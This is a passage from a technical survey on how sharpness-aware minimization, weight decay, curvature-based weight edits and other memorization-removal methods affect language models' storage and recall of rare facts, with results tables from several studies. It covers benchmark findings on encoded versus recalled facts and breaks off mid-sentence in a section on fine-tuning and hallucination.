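Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes flatness a goal of training. It looks for weights w whose loss stays low even after the most harmful change ε of length at most ρ:

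minimize over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Each training step approximates the most harmful change to the weights, because finding it exactly would take too long. The step computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and moves downhill using the new gradient. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

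In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) warn that this procedure doesn't necessarily minimize the highest nearby loss, because it computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. They argue that it works because the new gradient usually gives a better estimate of where the nearby high-loss region lies, so the step leads away from it more directly. But they also find that this estimate is often inaccurate.

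SAM first did well on images. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* that fine-tuning with SAM also improved language models' results on factual question sets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, especially when there was little training data. In pretraining, however, Singh and colleagues found that SAM did slightly worse than AdamW, the standard training algorithm, despite using more computation.

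They attribute this to the link between curvature and confidence. A model can reduce its sharpness by becoming a smoother function of its weights, or just by becoming overconfident. In image models, both routes contributed about equally for most of training. In language models, the route through the output scores dominated, and it tended to work against the other one. Their repair, Functional-SAM, uses the shifted weights only to work out how the outputs depend on the weights. It takes the prediction errors from the original weights, so overconfidence no longer helps. They also scale the uphill move separately for each weight, as AdamW does with its steps, which they call preconditioning. These are the results for a model with 24 million parameters:

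| Training method | Loss on new text | λmax | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| SAM with preconditioning | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM with preconditioning | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

Ordinary SAM had by far the lowest λmax and the worst loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, the repaired version still had a slightly lower loss than AdamW (2.61 against 2.63). These results count against the idea that persistent errors are sharp, because they imply that a model can flatten the loss around a wrong answer by becoming more confident in it.

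### Flatness and memorization in image models

Flatness can improve accuracy without reducing memorization. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, calculated Feldman's memorization scores for image networks trained with SAM and compared them with published scores for ordinary training. The SAM networks memorized more, and the increase was mostly among pictures with low and middling scores, such as close-ups of tigers' heads and tigers in water, rather than among the noisy pictures with the highest scores. SAM's gains in accuracy came mostly from unusual test pictures, as one would expect from Feldman's theorem, while ordinary training did slightly better on typical ones.

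The greater memorization also made it easier to tell which pictures were in the training data. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unseen CIFAR-10 pictures, one attack identified 12.5% of the training pictures for SAM networks, compared with 8.8% for ordinary ones. So SAM may help with rare examples instead of erasing them. This may not carry over to birthdays, because there are no similar cases that memorizing a birthday would help with.

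Mason-Williams and colleagues found that regularization doesn't reliably produce flat solutions. They trained image networks with and without weight decay, SAM and altered copies of the training pictures, then measured sharpness in ways that rescaling doesn't affect. The regularized networks were often sharper, and also more accurate and better calibrated. The pattern varied with the network and the training conditions. In simpler tasks, networks became sharper when the boundary between two classes was tighter, even if they classified every new point correctly.

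They conclude that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. By analogy, a birthday needs a very tight boundary, since a model must accept 1 April and reject 2 April with no rule to separate them. We would then expect a true but arbitrary fact to have a sharp loss simply because it is exact.

### Rare solutions in reinforcement learning

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, October 2026) reported what appears to be the first use of SAM in reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This tends to favour solutions the model already finds often, so correct but unusual solutions become even rarer.

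They applied SAM on some of the training steps and tested small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems. Across six comparisons, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points, though the margins of error overlapped in all six. The success rate on a single attempt stayed about the same. With SAM, a Qwen model lost the ability to solve 2.8% of the problems, compared with 6.3% without it.

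These solutions were rare in the model's own output, which is different from being rare in the training text. A mathematics problem can also have many correct solutions, unlike a question about someone's birthday. The experiment still suggests that flatter training can protect correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, and these may include weakly learned facts.

### The missing test on rare facts

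Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing SAM on factual recall in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They took OLMo-2 1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. The SAM model scored 20.4 on Natural Questions and 54.4 on TriviaQA, compared with 20.9 and 55.1 for the AdamW model. These differences are small and come from a single pair of models, and the gap was larger on school mathematics, where the SAM model scored 42.5 and the AdamW model 44.0. Watts and colleagues report overall scores, so stable results on common facts could hide a large loss on rare ones. They also used SAM only at the end of training, after the model had learned most of what it knew.

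SAM's benefit was clearer when the models were later changed. After further training on mathematics, the SAM model's average score across ten benchmarks, including both sets of factual questions, fell by 31% less than the AdamW model's. After compression to 4 bits per weight, it fell by 40% less. The formula ½ΔᵀHΔ explains why, since the same change to the weights does less damage where the loss is flatter. A SAM model could therefore start with slightly fewer facts than an AdamW model and still have more after alignment training. SAM didn't reduce forgetting in every case, however. One exception was training on a collection of texts about music.

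Whether this protection extends to singletons may depend on how many examples each training step uses. Watts and colleagues cite theory suggesting that SAM mainly reduces λmax when each step uses all the data, and the trace when each step uses one example. For the 100 obituaries, λmax is 1 and comes from the shared direction, while the private directions contribute 10 of the trace's 11. SAM with small batches would therefore act mostly on the birthdays. It might make their storage more robust or stop the model from storing them.

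Weight decay poses a more obvious risk. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty of ½dw² for each weight w, where d is the strength of the decay. Suppose the ideal position along every direction in the obituary example is 1, and d is 0.1. The best compromise between the loss and the penalty along a direction with average curvature c is c/(c + d). The shared direction keeps 91% of its value, but each private direction keeps only half. This raises the loss on Holdner's birthday by 1.25 and makes the correct date about 3.5 times less likely, although the model had room to store it. If 20 of the texts gave her birthday, its direction would keep 95% of its value.

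There is some evidence of this effect in language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the gap between a model's loss on training text and on new text shrinks steadily as weight decay gets stronger. It also cites work by Bordt and colleagues in which weight decay could make models forget individual benchmark questions they saw in pretraining. The gap could shrink because the model loses traces of particular documents, loses facts, or both. Strong weight decay also badly damaged the small networks that Zhou and colleagues trained to combine rare symbols, but those networks weren't language models recalling facts.

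Nobody appears to have published measurements of rare-fact recall under SAM or stronger weight decay. To test this directly, one could train copies of one model with AdamW, SAM and several strengths of weight decay on text that states each invented person's birthday once, ten times or a hundred times, then count correct, false and declined answers at each frequency. If some birthdays were deliberately misprinted, the same models would show whether curvature can separate true dates from false ones that appeared equally often.

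## Editing weights to remove memorized text, and what happens to facts

Weight decay and SAM act during training. A developer who discovers that a finished model recites novels or private records may not be able to afford to retrain it, so several groups have tried editing the finished weights instead. The edit that Merullo and colleagues published in October 2025 is the most informative about facts, because they measured closed-book recall before and after it. The edit removes the directions in the weights along which average loss is flattest, which memorized items tend to use, and it doesn't require a list of passages to remove.

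### Measuring curvature with K-FAC

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Merullo and colleagues edit matrices in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but not in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 11,000 columns has 44 million weights, so its Hessian would have nearly 2 quadrillion entries.

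K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces that table with two much smaller ones. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. For one token, let a be the list of numbers going into the matrix and g the gradient of the loss for the numbers coming out. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then gᵢ × aⱼ. The average product of two such gradients is an entry of the Fisher information, which matches the curvature of the loss if the tokens to predict come from the model's own probabilities. K-FAC treats inputs and gradients as if they varied independently, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages:

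average of (gᵢgₖ × aⱼaₗ) ≈ average of (gᵢgₖ) × average of (aⱼaₗ)

The first average fills a table called G, and the second fills a table called A. For the matrix above, the two tables together have 137 million entries. Merullo and colleagues filled them using about 20 million tokens of text similar to the model's training data.

Each eigenvector of A is a pattern in the inputs, and its eigenvalue μ measures how strongly that pattern appears on average. Each eigenvector of G is a pattern in the outputs, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the loss responds to it. Pairing an output pattern with an input pattern gives one direction in which the matrix can change. The curvature along it is about λ × μ, which Merullo and colleagues call the pair's mass. The edit has four steps:

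1. Rotate the weight matrix W into these directions by computing C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the strength with which W turns input pattern j into output pattern i.
2. Calculate the mass λᵢμⱼ of every pair and sort the pairs from largest to smallest.
3. Keep pairs from the top of the list until they hold a chosen fraction of the total mass.
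4. Set all the other entries of C to zero and rotate back.

For a 2×2 matrix with output eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and input eigenvalues of 3 and 0.5, the total mass is 17.5. A target of 60% keeps one eigenvalue pair, and a target of 85% keeps two.

| Output eigenvalue | Input eigenvalue | Mass | Running share of total | Kept at 60% | Kept at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 69% | Yes | Yes |
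| 1 | 3 | 3 | 86% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 97% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | No | No |

The rule doesn't use the size of the entry Cᵢⱼ, although that size affects the damage. By the quadratic formula for curvature, deleting a pair raises the average loss by about ½ × mass × C². If C is 6 for the last pair in the table and 1 for the first, deleting the last raises the loss by about 9 and deleting the first by about 6, yet the rule keeps the first. These estimates are rough, since the formula holds for small changes and the edit makes large ones. Still, the rule doesn't necessarily choose the deletions that raise the average loss the least.

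The rule also doesn't clearly separate skills from facts. In the earlier example of 100 obituaries, the shared direction has an average curvature of 1 and each of the 100 private directions has 0.1, for a total of 11. A 60% target would keep the shared direction and 56 of the birthdays, and tiny differences in curvature would determine whether Mia Holdner's was one of them.

The edit keeps the sharp directions and removes the flat ones, whereas SAM penalizes sharpness, so we can't predict SAM's effect on facts from the edit's effect.

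### What the edit did to OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public. They first checked that memorized text activated the flat directions more strongly than other text did. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

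They then tried targets from 60 to 90% on various layers. The best version kept 60% of the mass in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They used 500 memorized passages to choose these settings, so the method still needs some labelled examples. On 500 other passages, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On 512 well-known historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

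Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The damage varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Open-book questions | 93 to 99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74 to 86% |
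| Mathematics | 66 to 74% |
| Exact recitation | 3 to 16% |

TriviaQA gives the clearest comparison because Merullo and colleagues ran it with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Editing the weights lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edited model could still interpret the questions and find answers in a text, so most of the loss without the page must come from recall.

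In the table, the edit lowers scores much less on facts than on recited text, partly because the factual answers are shorter. A recitation fails if any token is wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely at every token, a 3.4% success rate over 48 tokens would mean an error rate of about 7% per token. The same calculation gives about 20% for the eight-token quotations. Closed-book questions, which usually have short answers, lost 14 to 26% of their score. The edit may therefore have done about as much damage per token to facts as to quotations.

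Performance on mathematics fell even more, although sums can be worked out from rules. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized its sums or whether exact calculation needs directions that few other tasks use. Either way, a developer who deletes the flat directions to get a model that knows less but reasons equally well may lose arithmetic too.

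Curvature may not be essential for suppressing recitation. A simpler edit, which deletes the smallest singular values of a matrix and uses no data about the loss, reduced recitation to 3.0% on training text and 17.5% on quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image model trained with 10% wrong labels. Both edits reduced the share of wrong labels that the model repeated from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit made it give the true label 66.5% of the time, against 58.9% for the simpler one. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The image model could work out the true labels once it lost the wrong ones, whereas a language model that loses Holdner's birthday has no way to infer it.

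### Which facts went

Merullo and colleagues also looked at 26 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's largest city. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. On common relations, including largest cities and the lead singers of bands, accuracy changed by only a few points and sometimes rose.

This is the most direct evidence so far that such an edit harms rare facts most, but it has several weaknesses. The order of the relations comes from an older OLMo model trained on different data. It reflects how readily that model learned a simple linear rule for each relation, which is related to frequency but isn't a count. It also ranks kinds of fact rather than individual facts, even though the head of Apple appears in far more text than the head of a regional bus company. Relations also differ in how easy they are to guess, since a country's capital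 is often its largest city, while nothing similar helps a model guess the name of a chief executive. And a relative fall can look large when accuracy was already low, since going from 10% to 2.2% is also a fall of 78%. Counting how often each company and its chief executive appear together in the training text, then comparing losses within that one relation, would remove most of these problems.

The benchmarks count correct answers, so they don't show whether the edited model declined the questions it could no longer answer or got them wrong. A few sample outputs suggest that it got them wrong. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model placed Privet Drive in London. Given a sentence to continue about the northern and western borders of Bloomfield Township, it wrote that they form the township's southern border. But the model was prompted to continue a text,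 so it had little opportunity to decline.

The language results also come from a single model family, OLMo-2. The edit worked on the 1-billion-parameter version too, reducing recitation of quotations from 98.5% to 27.7%, but other families may store facts differently.

Deleted text may also come back. When Merullo and colleagues altered the positions of the prompts, the edited 7-billion-parameter model recited an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6. They expect that further training could bring back more, as it has with other methods of removal. Lost facts might return in the same way, which would improve the model's recall of trivia but harm anyone who relied on the edit to protect private data.

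### When a useful feature is too weak to keep

Small networks allow a stricter test, because researchers can calculate the Fisher information for each layer exactly rather than approximate it with K-FAC. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, did this with an image classifier. They added 500 pictures of noise with random labels to its 50,000 training pictures, and the network memorized them all. When they kept only the sharpest 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on real pictures stayed close to its maximum, but the network recognized fewer than 30% of the noise pictures. The same operation on the last layer did not separate real pictures from noise.

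The separation also depended on the pictures used to measure curvature. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, one of the later layers separated memorized from ordinary pictures well when curvature was measured only on correctly labelled pictures, and much less well when mislabelled ones were included. The text a developer uses to measure curvature may likewise affect which facts an edit removes. A sample full of medical articles would probably protect facts about drug side effects better than a sample of general web pages.

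In the first layer of that network, wrongly labelled pictures contributed to sharp and flat directions in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones. Pure noise had contributed mostly to the flat ones. A misprinted birthday is more like a mislabelled picture than like noise, so the edit probably can't separate misprints from correct dates any better than a detector based on sharpness.

Bernstein and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain how useful information can disappear along with noise. The model has r useful features of various strengths and d noise features, each with a variance of 1. With few training examples, the measured variances of the noise features spread out around 1 by chance. A useful feature stands out from them only if its own variance exceeds

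1 + √(d / (n − r))

where n is the number of examples. With 100 noise features and n − r equal to 400, the threshold is 1.5. With n − r equal to 10,000, it is 1.1. An edit that discards low-variance directions deletes any useful feature below the threshold together with the noise. When few of the training labels are wrong, the linear model predicts best if nothing is deleted. When many are wrong, deleting some directions helps.

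A fact that appears once in a huge training text is useful in this sense but very weak. If the analogy holds, the edit does more harm than good when most of the rare facts in the training text are true. Bernstein and colleagues call this kind of edit de-memorization and distinguish it from unlearning, in which a developer chooses the items to delete. De-memorization can't target a particular fact, such as Holdner's birthday.

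### Edits aimed at listed passages

A developer who has a list of the passages to remove can try a narrower edit. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 ways of reducing recitation and got the best results from its own method, Balanced Subnet. This method learns a mask that marks each weight as kept or deleted. Training the mask raises the loss on the listed passages, while a second term penalizes deleting weights that matter for other text.

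Without the second term, the mask cut recitation on Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from 89.3% to 3.2% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4. With it, recitation fell to 6.5% and perplexity rose only to 22.7. Sakarvadia and colleagues planted artificial sequences in their smaller test models and tried to remove those, because in real text it is hard to tell whether a memorized string is an unwanted recitation or a fact people want. They judged side effects by perplexity and accuracy on number sequences, neither of which measures factual recall.

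Merullo and colleagues also ran Balanced Subnet on OLMo-2 7B. The model kept 98% of its original score on closed-book TriviaQA and 97% on PopQA, another set of factual questions, compared with 83% and 74% after their own curvature edit. But after Balanced Subnet, the model still recited 60.0% of the historical quotations, which were not on the list of text to remove, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit.

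Balanced Subnet looks less harmless in two respects. On the 26 factual relations, Merullo and colleagues report scores of 74.9 for the original model, 64.4 for their own edit and 0.268 for Balanced Subnet. If the last figure is a proportion, accuracy fell to 26.8%, a far larger loss than on the other factual tests. The model edited with Balanced Subnet also tended to repeat the word "measure" over and over when given memorized text, and sometimes did so after ordinary prompts, including one about the opposite of "up".

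*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes much smaller changes. Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by how active the neuron is, and adds the result to the model's running computation. Deleting a neuron removes its contribution in every context. Output vector editing instead finds the few neurons that contribute most to producing a chosen token of the recited passage. It rewrites their output vectors to make that token less likely while changing the neurons' direct effect on all other tokens as little as possible. The main version repeats this at several points in the passage, making at most five updates in total.

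The editing method was tested on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced almost exactly. An edit counted as a failure if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of choosing tokens, recovered the passage. The method's main version failed on 24.5% of the passages. REVS, an earlier method that made about 75 times as many updates, failed on 32.0%. On three other models, REVS suppressed more memorized text than the main version did.

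Hakimi and colleagues also checked other contexts in which the model had correctly predicted the same tokens. The edits damaged 19.3% of these predictions, compared with 4.1% for REVS. If a developer edited "April" out of Holdner's obituary, for example, the model might also fail to predict "April" in sentences about other people. General benchmark scores barely reflected this damage, changing by less than 0.4 percentage points after a single edit.

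The damage also grows with the number of edits. Accuracy on questions drawn from Wikidata had fallen by 1.3 percentage points after 50 edits and by 15.3 points after 100. After 100 edits, perplexity had also risen from 16.6 to about 69. These results depended heavily on the order of the edits. One order of the same 100 raised perplexity by only 1.5, and another raised it by 108. After 100 edits with REVS, accuracy on the Wikidata questions had fallen by only 0.8 points, but 26% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 3.7% after the 100 edits described above. A publisher with thousands of books would need far more than 100 edits.

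### Steering and pruning

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, leave the weights alone and correct the model's internal activity as it writes. They first compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question:

signal at a token = ln(probability from the model) − ln(probability from the reference)

The method calculates two directions in the model's activity from the tokens with a positive signal. The first detects when the model is probably reciting, and the second makes the recited token less likely. During generation, the correction applies only when the response along the first direction passes a threshold.

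Their example is a memorized phone number. Both models give the word "is" a high probability after "phone number", so the signal there is about zero, while the digits have a high signal because only one model was trained on them. Holdner's birthday would also have a high signal. If the model gives 1 April a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 1 in 365, the signal is about 5.8. The signal measures something close to counterfactual memorization, which learning an arbitrary fact always requires, so it can't separate private details from public facts. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high signal at an isolated token may reflect legitimate learning.

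One variant might do less harm to short facts, though this is untested. It applies the correction only from the second consecutive token that passes the threshold, so a one-token date could go uncorrected while a long recitation would still be corrected. On Pythia 2.8B, the ordinary version reduced recitation from 66.5% to 14.2% and raised perplexity from 22.4 to 24.9. The variant reduced recitation to 17.5% and raised perplexity to 24.0.

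Other researchers remove whole attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. Large models have hundreds of them. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) froze a model's weights and learned an on-off switch for each head. They switched off as many heads as they could without worsening predictions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method doesn't need a list of memorized passages.

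Removing 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads cut the number of passages it recited from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved its perplexity on other WikiText articles, from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing the same number of heads at random cut recitation further, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 147. A fall in recitation therefore means little by itself, because a model that can barely predict text can't recite it either.

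The choice of heads matters as much as the number. In the earlier *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) deleted the smallest weights in the attention layers of Pythia 12B. Recitation fell from 2.2% to 0.8% of the sampled passages, but perplexity rose from 7.4 to 10.8. The learned switches avoided this increase, at least on the kind of text that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used to set them. They acknowledge that their tests may not reflect factual recall, and a model tuned to predict typical Wikipedia prose could do well while losing the names and dates in it. Small per-token error rates also reduce recitation quickly. If each of 32 tokens had an independent 7.4% chance of being wrong, that alone would explain the whole fall from 5,540 to 473, so many one-token facts might survive.

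The main results for each method are below. The researchers used different models and definitions of recitation, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Method | Model | Recitation | Perplexity | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature edit | OLMo-2 7B | 99.9% to 3.4% | 19.0 to 22.8 | Kept 74 to 86% |
| Balanced Subnet | Pythia 6.9B | 89.3% to 6.5% | 19.5 to 22.7 | Kept 97 to 98% on two tests with OLMo-2 7B |
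| Output vector editing | OLMo-7B | 100% to 24.5%, editing one passage at a time | 16.6 to 17.9 after 50 edits | Down 1.3 points after 50 edits, 15.3 after 100 |
| Steering | Pythia 6.9B | 89.3% to 7.0% | 19.5 to 29.2 | Not among the main tests |
| Head pruning | GPT-2 XL | Down 91.5% | 10.1 to 9.2 | Not tested |

Even results for the same method on the same model can conflict. When Zhang and colleagues ran Balanced Subnet on Pythia 6.9B, 86.7% of the memorized passages remained, while Sakarvadia and colleagues had reported 6.5%. Perplexity was also lower in the rerun, at 17.2, so the mask probably removed much less. Balanced Subnet has several settings to tune, and a rival team running a comparison may not find the best ones.

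### Writing new facts into flat directions

If flat directions have little effect on general skills, a developer can also use them to store new facts. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the same K-FAC calculation. It trains a model on the new facts, but before each update it rotates the gradient into the curvature directions, sets the components along the sharp directions to zero and rotates the gradient back. In the two-by-two example, with a threshold of 85%, training could change only the pairs with masses of 2 and 0.5.

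In one experiment, researchers measured curvature on Wikipedia text and then changed 3,000 facts in Llama-3 8B Instruct. The edited model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time when the prompt set up the exchange as question answering, and 57.4% of the time when it didn't. For reworded questions, these rates fell to 69.0% and 50.9%. After the edits, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and stayed at 69.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After ordinary training on the same facts, the model gave the new answer only 46.8% of the time, even with the question-answering setup, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 50.0%.

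Merullo's results suggest a loss that these benchmarks would not detect. The flat directions in OLMo-2 held part of the model's closed-book knowledge, so new facts written there may overwrite old ones. Common facts are better protected because they add to the average curvature. Ikram and colleagues found that as few as 100 text samples were enough to preserve general skills, but 100 samples can mention only a tiny fraction of the rare facts stored in a model. None of their benchmarks tests recall of such facts, so a model could learn 3,000 new answers and lose as many rare facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, without any decline in its scores.

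The two edits would also conflict if they used the same matrices, curvature measurements and threshold, because Merullo's edit would delete exactly the components in which CrispEdit had stored its changes. The teams edited different matrices, so the overlap would be smaller in practice. But a developer who updates a model's facts with CrispEdit and later removes memorized text with Merullo's edit could still undo many of the updates, unless the architecture stores facts apart from skills.

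Ikram and colleagues also built a version for facts that arrive in batches. After each batch, it measures the curvature of the loss on the new facts and adds this to a running average, so that edits for later batches avoid the directions used for earlier ones. A developer could try to protect existing rare facts the same way, by including them in the text used to measure curvature and giving them extra weight. The developer would need a list of the facts worth keeping, including ones as obscure as Holdner's birthday.

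## How alignment training changes access to stored facts

A model that gets Mia Holdner's birthday wrong may not have stored the date in its weights, or it may have stored the date but fail to produce it. More training text or a search system can supply a missing date, while a different prompt or better alignment training might be enough to recover a stored one. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish these cases, so when scores on rare facts fall after a weight edit or alignment training, the facts may still be stored.

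### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They used WikiProfile, a Google benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and called a fact encoded if a model can reproduce it in a setting like its training text. For example, to test whether a model has encoded the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, they give it the Wikipedia text up to the club's name and have it complete the sentence. In a second version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a direct question. The model tries each version eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are right.

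An encoded fact counts as recalled only if the model also answers four questions correctly without the passage: two wordings of where Oasis played its first gig, and two of the reverse question, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count either way, so the scores give little information about refusals that hide known answers.

Calderon and colleagues asked the questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They graded more than 4 million responses from 13 models. These are the results for four of them, as percentages of all the facts:

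| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |

Recall failed most often on rare facts. GPT-5 encoded 90.7% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 98.4% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 52.9% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 77.8% of those from the most-viewed pages. So about 43% of all the rare facts were encoded but not recalled without thinking, while 9% failed the encoding test.

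Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83.0% of encoded facts and the reversed ones for 74.0%. With multiple-choice questions, it did better on the reversed ones (90.7% against 86.0%). Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored the link in both directions but is less reliable at producing it in reverse.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 26.4 percentage points for rare facts and 16.0 for popular ones. With thinking, models designed for it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall, but only about 5 to 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. The questions each require a single stated fact and usually little reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

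### How much the encoding test proves

The encoding standard is easier to meet, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding items but all four recall questions. Suppose a model passed each item about popular facts 94% of the time and each item about rare ones 85% of the time, independently and with or without the passage. It would appear to encode 99.6% of the popular facts and 98% of the rare ones, and to recall 78% and 52%. Those recall figures are almost the same as GPT-5's, even though the questions in this example are no harder than the encoding items. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the real distortion must be smaller. But the scoring rule may still explain part of the contrast between the narrow encoding gap and the wide recall gap.

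Requiring correct answers to both direct and reversed questions also raises the failure rate. With thinking turned off, Gemini 3 Pro failed at least one question on 27.6% of facts, and in 47% of those cases it failed only the reversed questions. If only direct questions counted, it would have failed on about 15% of facts. Lucky guesses don't explain the high encoding scores, because the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from half of the answers to 99%.

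A more basic problem is that a model may have stored only part of a fact. The earlier model with 5 bits about Holdner's birthday would name the right date only about 9% of the time. Given the true date and three random wrong ones, it would choose correctly about 96% of the time, because the wrong dates would rarely be among the 11 or so consistent with those 5 bits. Success at multiple choice therefore doesn't show that the whole fact is in the weights. The passage in the encoding test can also supply missing bits. Calderon and colleagues rejected facts that could be guessed from the passage, but a clue too weak to reveal a date by itself could still complete one the model had partly stored.

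The same caution applies to a test in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer. For answers of at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random token lowered accuracy. But the cue itself gives information about the answer. If the model with 5 bits learned that Holdner's birthday was in April, its chance of getting the date right would rise from 9% to about 68%, assuming that its candidate dates were scattered over the year. Sok and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for other evidence. Without the cue, the models' sampled reasoning corrected most of the same errors. That is better evidence of storage, because reasoning can draw only on the question and the weights.

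WikiProfile also doesn't cover the rarest facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could test small models as well. The facts come from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages, which developers tend to favour in training data and other websites often copy. Page views measure how many people read a page, not how often its facts appear in the training text. Facts from even the least-viewed pages probably appear there more often than facts about a person mentioned only in one obituary.

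### Capacity or access

For the largest models and the kinds of facts in WikiProfile, access seems to be a bigger limit than storage. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), Google's summary of the work, suggests that future gains in accuracy may therefore come less from larger models or more data. The storage explanation still fits small models. Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. In the three smallest Gemma models, unlike the other ten models, the gap between rare and popular facts was not much larger for recall than for encoding.

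Even large models probably also fail on singletons because they haven't stored them. GPT-5's encoding failures were nearly six times as common for rare pages as for popular ones, and the rate should be higher still for facts that appear even less often. The findings on frequency thresholds in pretraining also support this explanation.

WikiProfile doesn't test the main prediction of Guo and Li's storage bound, which concerns the false claims a model accepts. A model could encode every fact in the benchmark and still accept many false statements about the same subjects. Calderon and colleagues also tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether alignment training caused the recall failures. Testing that requires comparing the same model before and after further training.

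### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Alignment training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learns slowly from examples containing facts it doesn't know. As it learns these examples, it starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They asked the model each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt, and kept the facts it always got right (known) or never got right (unknown). They then trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When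 they trained it only on known facts, accuracy finished at 96%.

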